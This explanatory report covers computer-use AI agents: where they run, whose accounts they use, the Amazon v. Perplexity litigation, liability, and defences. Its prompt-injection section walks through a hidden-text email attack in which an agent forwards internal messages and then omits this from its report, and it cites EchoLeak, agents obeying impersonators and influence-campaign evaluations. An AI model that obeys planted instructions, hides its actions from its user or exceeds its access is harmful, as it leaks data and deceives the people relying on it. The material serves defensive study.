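An employer who hands part of a job to an agent has to decide which computer the agent uses and whose account it works under. Suppose an employee wants an agent to file her expense report for a business trip. The hotel bill is in her email, the form is on a website that her company pays for, and she is logged in to both on her laptop. She and her company have four main options.

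| Where the agent works | What it can reach | Who can see its actions | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual computer in the provider's data centre | Public websites, plus the files and accounts she gives it | The provider, and the employee if she watches | The employee or the provider |
| Her logged-in browser | Every website where she is logged in | The provider, the employee, and her company if it monitors the browser | The employee, the provider, or her company if it manages the browser |
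| Her own desktop | Her files and installed programs as well | The provider, the employee, and her company if it monitors the laptop | The employee, the provider, or her company if it manages the laptop |
| A separate machine with its own account | Only what the company has opened to that account | The provider and the company | The provider, or the company by suspending the account |

The provider, meaning the company that runs the model, receives the agent's screenshots in all four arrangements, unless the customer runs an open model on its own hardware. The owner of the expense website can see and block activity on its site, but in the first three arrangements the agent's actions normally appear under the employee's name.

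The computer an agent runs on and the account it uses are separate choices. An agent on a virtual computer could have its own login, and an agent on a separate machine could use the employee's.

### From remote browsers to the user's own desktop

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, credits Anthropic with pioneering computer use through its October 2024 beta. In that beta, Anthropic supplied the model, and developers connected it to a computer of their choice.

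OpenAI decided for its users where the agent would run. Operator, released in January 2025, worked in a browser on OpenAI's machines, so the employee would have had to log in to the expense website there. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, was released in July 2025 and had a fuller virtual computer. According to iClarified (2025), the user could take over the browser or stop the task at any time, and the agent could run commands or fetch information from a connected Gmail account. The employee could therefore have let it find the hotel bill instead of uploading the file herself. OpenAI retired Operator at the end of August 2025 and removed ChatGPT agent a year later, directing users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work, and to a separate cloud browser. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its own agent with a virtual computer, Perplexity Computer, in February 2026.

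Running an agent on a virtual computer protects the employee's laptop, because an agent that deletes the wrong file deletes only a copy. But the virtual computer starts without the employee's logins. Websites can also detect that the visit comes from a data centre, and some blocked OpenAI's Operator.

An agent in the user's own browser avoids both problems. Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, in July 2025. Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, the following month, and Google added its own agent to Chrome in January 2026. OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that "all automation happens locally in your browser".

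Local automation can still send data off the laptop. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next. If an expense form displays an employee's bank details, a picture of them may go to Perplexity, even though the clicks happen on her machine.

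OpenAI announced on July 9, 2026 that it was closing its Atlas browser. Users had about 30 days to save their data before the browser was due to stop working on August 9, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the closure a reshuffle more than a retreat, since OpenAI was moving the browsing agent into a new desktop application.

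ChatGPT Work launched on the same day as that announcement. It gathers material from a user's applications and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Fireside Alpha's *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, a presenter at the launch asked ChatGPT to tidy a collection of Apple Notes. The agent moved notes and made folders with its own cursor while the presenter did other things on the same computer.

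Some coding tools can now operate desktop applications too. On October 1, 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets its Copilot assistant do this on macOS and Windows. Its demonstration video shows Copilot working through an expense report in Safari. *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the code editor Cursor can now click and type in any graphical program installed on the developer's machine. When Anthropic's Cowork appeared in January 2026, it had narrower access, to folders that the user selected.

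OpenClaw, the open-source harness that did well in the macOS tests, can run on the user's everyday computer or on a spare one. When it runs on a spare machine and has its own email address, it is an example of the fourth arrangement. OpenAI sells companies a loosely similar product called OpenAI Presence, announced in July 2026. Each Presence agent starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing issues, and gets only the knowledge and system access that job requires.

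### The employee's login and the agent's own

Suppose first that the agent files the expense report under the employee's login. After she signs in, the expense website gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so that she doesn't have to keep typing her password. An agent in that browser doesn't need her password, and it can do anything her login allows. It can probably change the bank account that receives her reimbursements, and if she manages a team, it may be able to approve other people's claims.

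The expense system will also record everything the agent does as her work. If the hotel bill is entered twice, an auditor cannot tell from that record whether she or the agent made the mistake. The provider may have a history of the run, but her company wouldn't think to ask for it without knowing that an agent was involved.

She can limit the damage somewhat by giving the agent access to fewer of her accounts. From March 2026, Atlas users could sign in with several ChatGPT accounts, such as one for work and one for personal use, each with its own cookies and browsing history. An agent running under her work account would not have been logged in to her personal bank, but it could still have done anything she could do in the expense system.

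Some services store the user's login details instead of relying on an open browser session. In September 2026 Amazon objected that Muse, a new assistant from Meta, appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since a password can be stored on the provider's servers and still be hidden from the model. The user then has to trust the provider's storage as well as the agent's judgement.

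Now suppose the company creates a separate account for the agent. The account can prepare expense reports but cannot submit or approve them. The employee forwards the hotel bill, the agent fills in the form, and she checks and submits it under her own name. The system records the agent's actions and hers under separate accounts. If the agent starts misfiling bills, an administrator can suspend its account without locking her out of hers.

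Giving the agent its own narrow account is safer but less convenient. In the expense task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent needed the user's inbox, bank transactions and an old report that contained the employee number. An agent with a narrow account could see none of these. The company would have to let the agent into each one, restoring much of the access it had meant to withhold, or the employee would have to collect the documents, which is much of the work. Someone also has to set up the account, pay for it if the software charges per user, and close it when the company stops using the agent.

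A company can give an agent a separate, restricted login to its own expense system, but a customer usually cannot create one at an online shop. Outside the workplace, agents therefore mostly use the customer's own login.

### Software without an API

If the expense system had an API, a developer could connect the agent to it directly, without giving it a screen. An API connection can be limited to particular operations, such as creating a draft. But someone has to build and maintain the connection, and many programs have no API. GitHub presents Copilot's new feature partly as a way to automate older programs that have only a graphical interface.

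Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader version of this argument at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), he said that having to write connectors had held the field back, although people could already use the tools being connected. Like commands built specially for agents, connectors are hardest to justify for software that few employees use.

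Connectors also let the software's owner control access, because the owner decides what the API offers and to whom. An agent that works through the screen needs only a user who can log in, so it can bypass both the owner's decision and the work of building a connector.

Developers mostly propose routine jobs for these agents. OpenAI lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, drafting summaries in email, and installing and testing software. GitHub suggests summarising notifications or updating a presentation. In February 2026 OpenAI adjusted Atlas so that its agent would persist with tedious requests, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. OpenAI probably made this change because users were asking for such work, but the other examples show what companies want customers to delegate, which may differ from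 what customers do delegate.

### How much people use them

The number of products is a poor guide to the number of users. Forlini wrote in September 2026 that computer use was "still not a mainstream part of working on a computer for most people". This is a reporter's judgement, not a survey result, but it is consistent with how companies released the products. OpenAI left access to GPT-6 Astra off by default for enterprise customers, and their administrators had to enable it. Copilot users have to switch computer use on, and their employers can disable it.

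Developers' announcements do name some companies that use the agents. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The executive says Cognition was building the model into Devin on launch day, and that the model's computer use had improved how Devin tests software. This use is plausible, since testing a program often means clicking through it. But OpenAI chose the quotation for an advertisement, and the quotation gives no figures for how many tests Devin runs this way or how often they succeed.

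It is also unclear whether the closures of ChatGPT agent and Atlas reflect weak demand. Each product lasted about a year or less, which would be odd if it had become essential to many people. But OpenAI kept the underlying ability and offered it in other products, so the closures may reflect how the ability was packaged more than how much people wanted it.

Amazon's reaction is another kind of indirect evidence. The company took the prospect of customers sending agents to its shop seriously enough to build technical barriers and go to court, whether or not many were doing so.

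### Amazon v. Perplexity

The lawsuit began because Comet's users wanted its assistant to shop for them in their own Amazon accounts, and Amazon did not want it there. The question was whether the customers' permission could override Amazon's refusal.

In August 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt file to tell more AI companies' automated visitors to stay away. The file contains requests that a visitor's software can ignore. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that the list of companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, whose browsing agent is Project Mariner. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of its further steps against Comet, Perplexity's browser. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier around customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released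 a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive in September that the visits were unauthorised, sent a formal demand to stop on October 31 and sued in November.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. It argued that a customer can't grant access to Amazon's computers. It had a strong precedent in a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place and kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a website may shut out another company even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

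Amazon also objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called this a trespass that was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". A spokesperson later compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

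Perplexity replied that an agent is a form of help and that customers may choose who helps them. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor". It also said that login details stay on the user's device and that the assistant works for the user. Its narrower legal argument was that Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers.

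Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, since an agent that goes straight to a product skips the advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* put Amazon's advertising revenue at $17.7 billion in a single quarter. Amazon said it was concerned about a worse shopping experience, but it was also developing its own shopping assistants. These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with Amazon's statements about what is good for its customers, though they don't make its legal claim wrong.

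The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. It ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts, but the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it was due to take effect.

At the June hearing, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to Stockopedia.

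On August 4 the panel rejected that analogy and cancelled the order. Its reasoning, as set out in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), went roughly like this:

1. To access a computer, under this law, is to enter it.
2. The law applies to whoever does the entering, which means a person or a company and not a piece of software.
3. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.
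4. So the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity did not.

Power Ventures differed because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

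The panel did not decide whether a customer's permission can override the website's refusal, because it concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The ruling is also not a final verdict, since the panel judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far.

The legal position may depend on where the agent runs, even if the user sees almost no difference. An agent in the user's browser reaches a website through the user's computer. An agent on the provider's virtual computer reaches it from the provider's machines, which is closer to what Power Ventures did. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. This gives developers a reason to prefer the browser, although a virtual computer does more to keep an agent away from the user's other accounts.

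In a footnote to the ruling, the panel wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, asks in a comment there whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. He writes that if contracts could bar any kind of visitor, people might incur serious liability by failing to read the terms of every site they use, but also that Amazon had made its wishes clear and the law usually gives some weight to that. The same question would arise for the employee if her company's expense provider prohibited agents. Under the court's reasoning, she would be the visitor when an agent ran in her browser, so she or her company would be breaking the terms.

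Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then turned to contract law. It began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

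The next day Amazon filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. A mistake about how Comet's traffic travels could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's.

### Who answers for a purchase or a contract

Suppose the employee had asked an agent before the trip to book a refundable hotel room for under $200, and it booked a non-refundable one for $300. The August ruling called the agent a tool, but it doesn't determine who would have to pay for the room. The panel noted "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws.

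Older law covers part of the problem. Under the U.S. E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract remains valid even if an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. Congress was thinking of much simpler software, such as automatic ordering systems. The condition is easy to meet if the employee names a room and a price and the agent books exactly that, but harder if the agent ignores her instructions.

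The hotel would still have a good argument that she has to pay, because it received an ordinary booking from a logged-in customer and had no way of knowing what she had told her agent. She might try to recover the difference from the agent's developer, but the outcome would depend on the developer's terms and on whether a court considered the product defective. If she was booking for work, her employer might bear the loss instead.

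Courts have so far shown little interest in treating the software as the responsible party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Responsibility was easier to assign in that case because the airline ran the chatbot on its own website. It is much less clear who should pay for a mistake when an employee uses one company's agent to buy from a second company on behalf of a third.

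Which login the agent uses affects what an employee and her company can prove. If the agent submits a duplicate hotel bill under the employee's login, the company will question her first, and she may struggle to show that she never saw the second claim. If the agent prepares the claim under its own account, the company can see from the record that the agent entered the bill twice and that she approved the result. But the agent can't repay the money, so the company still has to decide which person is responsible for what the agent files.

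## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An employee's agent may open emails from airlines, shops and strangers while looking for a hotel bill. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text or images into material like this to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the employee's computer, only a way to get the text or images in front of the agent.

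Suppose an agent sends a confidential contract to the wrong person. The user may have asked for the leak, the agent may have confused two colleagues called Anna, or an email in the inbox may have contained an instruction to send it. In the first case the user wants the harm, in the second nobody does, and in the third the writer of the email does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent the third case, because the user's request was harmless. Training it to read more carefully also does little, because the agent read the email correctly.

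AI companies call this indirect prompt injection. OpenAI also tests for "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. The attack rates below are all for indirect injection.

### Why agents follow a stranger's instructions

The earlier notation uses separate symbols for the user's instruction $i$ and the observation $o_t$, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens. A harness can label text from outside, such as an email, but it can't force the model to respect the labels, because how the model responds to any text depends on what it learned in training.

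Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers now send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from data.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds. The expense task in *OSWORLD 2.0* required the agent to follow a reimbursement guide that someone other than the user had written, and much office work also involves following such instructions. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker will try to write one that seems to.

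### From an email to an unwanted action

An attack on the employee's agent might go like this:

1. The attacker sends her an email that looks like a booking confirmation. It also contains a line, in white text on a white background, asking for recent internal messages to go to an outside address.
2. She asks her agent to find her hotel bill and add it to her expense claim.
3. The agent searches her inbox and opens the email. The harness passes the text to the model along with her request.
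4. The model treats the attacker's line as part of the job and writes tool calls that forward the messages.
5. The harness carries out the calls from her account.
6. The agent finds the real hotel bill, adds it to the claim and tells her that it has finished.

She may never find out, because the agent's final report can be accurate and still leave out the forwarding. White text on white doesn't show in a screenshot, so this version would work only on an agent that reads the email's underlying text. To fool an agent that works from screenshots, the attacker would have to make the line visible, perhaps in small print below the signature. Anthropic uses a similar example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

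The attack is serious because the agent can see private data, reads outside content and can send messages. An agent that only summarises public news pages might repeat a falsehood, but it has no private data to leak. An agent that reads an inbox but can't send anything or open links can't pass on what it reads. If the agent can spend money, the attacker doesn't need private data. Agents that browse the web are especially exposed because, according to Anthropic, any web page, embedded document or advertisement could contain malicious instructions.

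Security researchers have found such weaknesses in commercial products. One was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could use it to extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve that email along with the user's own files. The planted instructions led Copilot to put private data into a link, which the user's software opened automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025.

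Coding agents have had the same problem. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University compromised agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through ordinary GitHub activity, such as comments. None of these products was operating a full desktop at the time, but a desktop agent may read the same emails and comments and can usually take more actions in response.

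### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model that it trained to write attacks. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was thus 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%. But GPT-6 Astra had practised against the same kind of attacker during training, which probably inflates its score. Other models in the family are weaker. Cross gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, which would mean about 14 times as many failures as GPT-6 Astra if the tests were the same.

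OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote prompt injections against leading models, and kept about 1,800 of them, favouring those that worked on several models. The attacks are designed to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make unauthorised payments.

The table shows results from the companies' system cards. "General" protections are Anthropic's usual filters for dangerous subjects such as hacking, and they can hand a request to an older model. "Specific" protections look for prompt injection. For tests with more than one attempt, the last column gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

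| Model | Attacker and kind of task | Attempts | Protections | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | 1 | not given | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | 1 | not given | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | on | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | general | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | general | 1.0% |
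| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, graphical tasks only | 15 | general | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacker, coding | 200 | general | 77.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacker, coding | 200 | general and specific | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive attacker, graphical tasks | 200 | none | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive attacker, graphical tasks | 200 | specific | 57.1% |

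On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 did considerably better than GPT-6 Astra, even without specific protections. The comparison is fairly sound because the companies used almost the same number of attacks from the same competitions. These results date from September 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

An overall score can understate the risk for computer-use agents. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when it used other software tools. The gap was even larger for Opus 4.6, against which an adaptive attacker never succeeded in coding. Anthropic used different scenarios for the two settings, so the gap doesn't show that the screen itself was the cause.

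Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker adapts to what the model does. Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all of the benchmark's coding attacks, but Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, Shade, succeeded against it at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Shade succeeded in only 7 of the 40. A company that chooses a model for its ability can therefore end up with one that is easier to attack.

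A low score can also just mean that the attacks are old. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had a 0% attack success rate on Anthropic's earlier graphical test. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts. The increase on the fixed benchmark was smaller. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, but Anthropic later reported 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

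The same article reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is true of an attack on one particular company, but an attacker can also buy the same product, practise on their own inbox, and send out only the version that worked.

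PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. However, it says it verifies each success with a fixed check instead of a model's judgement.

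### An academic test on full desktops

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built *RedTeamCUA*, which joins a virtual desktop to working copies of websites. It can test whether an instruction planted on a website makes the agent harm the computer, for example by deleting a file. The benchmark has 864 examples. Many tests start with the malicious text already on the screen, so that an agent doesn't appear safe only because it failed to reach the text.

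The attack succeeded in 42.9% of cases against an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator, both of which are now old. Agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, and often failed only because they couldn't finish it. A low success rate can therefore come from incompetence, and an agent that gets better at ordinary work will also get better at carrying out the attacker's instructions unless it learns to resist them.

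### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded against the graphical agent in 17.8% of single attempts, with extended reasoning and no safeguards. Given 200 attempts, Shade succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, that rate would be $1 - 0.822^{200}$, or almost exactly 100%.

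The likely reason is that some of the attacker's goals were much harder than others. Anthropic counted how many goals the attacker reached at least once, and the percentages fit a test with 14 goals, of which it reached 11. Suppose attacks never work on three goals and work 22.7% of the time on each of the other 11. The average for a single attempt is then

$$\frac{11 \times 22.7\% + 3 \times 0\%}{14} \approx 17.8\%,$$

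but 200 attempts would almost certainly reach all 11 vulnerable goals and none of the others, which gives 78.6%. The real pattern was probably less tidy, and Shade also changes its attacks as it goes.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same effect on a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeed 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt were independent, the success rate would be 38% within ten, close to the reported rate, and 99% within 100, far above it.

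A company therefore can't work out its own risk from an average. A persistent attacker will probably succeed if the company's expense workflow is one of the vulnerable cases, but may otherwise still fail after hundreds of attempts.

The same formula shows what happens when an agent with a very low failure rate meets many attacks. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's test was 0.21%. Over 1,000 independent attacks,

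$$P = 1 - 0.9979^{1000} \approx 88\%.$$

With 100 attacks, the chance would be about 19%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77%, it would already be about 98%.

The 88% figure assumes the attempts are independent. That is doubtful if someone sends one email to 1,000 people who use the same agent, because the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is $1{,}000 \times 0.0021 = 2.1$ whether or not the attempts are independent. If the outcomes are closely linked, the attacker is less likely to succeed at all, but an attack that works may reach hundreds of inboxes.

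Neither figure predicts an ordinary user's risk. OpenAI's rate comes from attacks that an AI model designed to be difficult, and most emails and web pages contain no attack. An attacker with a better method could also do much more damage than 0.21% suggests. The calculation still shows why a developer with millions of users can't treat 99.79% as nearly perfect.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with several defending models. According to the company's explanation, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could learn to be safe by ignoring every email. As the defenders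 improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI says it used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. It also manipulated an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

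This defence teaches a model to resist only the kinds of attack it has encountered. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI still needs people to find attacks that use images or develop over several turns. This is a large gap for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and may work for hundreds of steps.

Training doesn't guarantee security either. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lower failure rate on known attacks doesn't make a system secure, because an unknown attack may still succeed.

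### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, usually a model itself, that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses probes that inspect a tool's output, such as the text of a web page, before Claude acts on it. In its coding product, a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the inbox example, the probes might detect the planted line, and the second classifier might block the forwarding.

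If each classifier missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and an instruction that looks like a routine business request may get past both for the same reason. In the test on Fable 5.1, Anthropic's probes reduced the number of coding scenarios in which Shade succeeded from 31 to 18 out of 40, still almost half.

Classifiers also raise false alarms. An office assistant that stops whenever an email contains a request would be useless, so developers have to decide how cautious to be. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in actual use than the previous ones. In a browser test, attacks got through in 0.77% of scenarios with the new safeguards and 0.26% with the previous ones. The difference is two scenarios out of 389, so it may be due to chance.

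### Separating trusted and untrusted content

Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. This helps only to the extent that the model treats the marked material as untrusted. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, prevents attacks that use planted instructions through information flow control.

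Information flow control leaves the final decision about an action to ordinary software instead of the model. The software tracks where each piece of information came from and applies fixed rules to it. For example, a rule might forbid an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending internal messages to an outside address. The software blocks the action however persuasive the email is. For the actions the rules cover, this protects much better than training does.

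Restricting how an agent uses outside information also blocks some legitimate work. If an employee asks her agent to pay an invoice, the amount and account number have to come from the supplier's document. A rule against using outside information for payments would stop the payment, while an exception for invoices would encourage attackers to send fake ones. Screenshots are also a problem because one image of an inbox can show the employee's own notes next to a stranger's message, and the software would have to work out which pixels came from whom.

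The system also has to identify the person giving instructions, because separating the owner's messages from everyone else's doesn't help if the agent believes a stranger who claims to be the owner. *Agents of Chaos* tested agents with impersonation and other tricks. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, which gave those people access they should not have had.

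### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest defence is to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what it can achieve. The agent could have its own account with narrow permissions, and a shopping agent could have a prepaid card with $50 on it. These limits work even against attacks that nobody has thought of, because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. Developers can also have the agent ask the user before it sends or buys anything.

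Restricting access again makes the agent less convenient, since an attacker needs the same access that makes an agent useful in an inbox. One compromise is to have an agent with no access to private data read web pages and pass only a price or a date to a second agent that can make the booking. An attacker could still supply a false price, but would find it much harder to fit an instruction into a field that accepts only a number. This works better for routine tasks with predictable information than for open-ended ones, where the second agent would soon need to read the page itself.

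## Harmful tasks requested by users

Narrow permissions protect a user from attackers, but they do little against misuse, in which the user requests something harmful. Greater accuracy doesn't help either, because it also makes the agent more useful to a fraudster.

Some misuse comes from people who are not professional criminals. For example, a café owner who asks an agent for twenty fake five-star reviews may think of it as marketing.

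### What operating a computer adds to advice

An agent asked to produce fake reviews can open the accounts, write the reviews and post them, while a chatbot that only gives advice leaves those steps to the user. Much of a chatbot's harmful advice is also available from a search engine, but a message or payment affects someone as soon as the agent sends it.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists uses the company prohibited, including invading other people's privacy, impersonating people without consent, and misleading others about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent. In one published example, a user told Operator to order regulated chemicals for delivery to a home address, and Operator declined.

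Labour has always limited this kind of abuse. Someone who wants a thousand fake accounts has to fill in a thousand forms or pay people to do it. In the speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, short desktop tasks cost roughly $0.11 to $0.71 each in model fees. At those prices, a thousand sign-ups by an agent would cost about $110 to $710. The real cost would be higher, because websites require phone numbers, set puzzles and close suspicious accounts.

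Anthropic tests whether a model running a covert social media campaign can adapt when platforms ban its accounts and limit how fast they can post. The test uses simulated platforms and gives the model tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. The model is told to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to lower turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training because it wants to measure ability rather than willingness.

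At the hardest level, this version of Claude Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two campaigns, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted customers.) Its scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with running deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because Claude also played the people the campaign was trying to influence. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can do the clerical work of a campaign, which may be enough for spam or fake reviews, but weak evidence that it could change anyone's mind.

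### When every step looks harmless

Most of an agent's work on a harmful task is ordinary clicking, and the harm may be apparent only from the full sequence of actions. This makes some requests hard to judge.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to put the public work histories of 200 engineers into a spreadsheet. A man asks the same agent to collect everything public about a former girlfriend, including her new employer, the gym in her photos and the café where she posts on Saturday mornings. For both users, the agent copies text from pages that anyone can see. But the man's spreadsheet shows where a particular woman is likely to be and when, which no single page did. What someone could do with the collected information, and whether the people in it would have reason to fear that, is a better guide to harm than the number of profiles.

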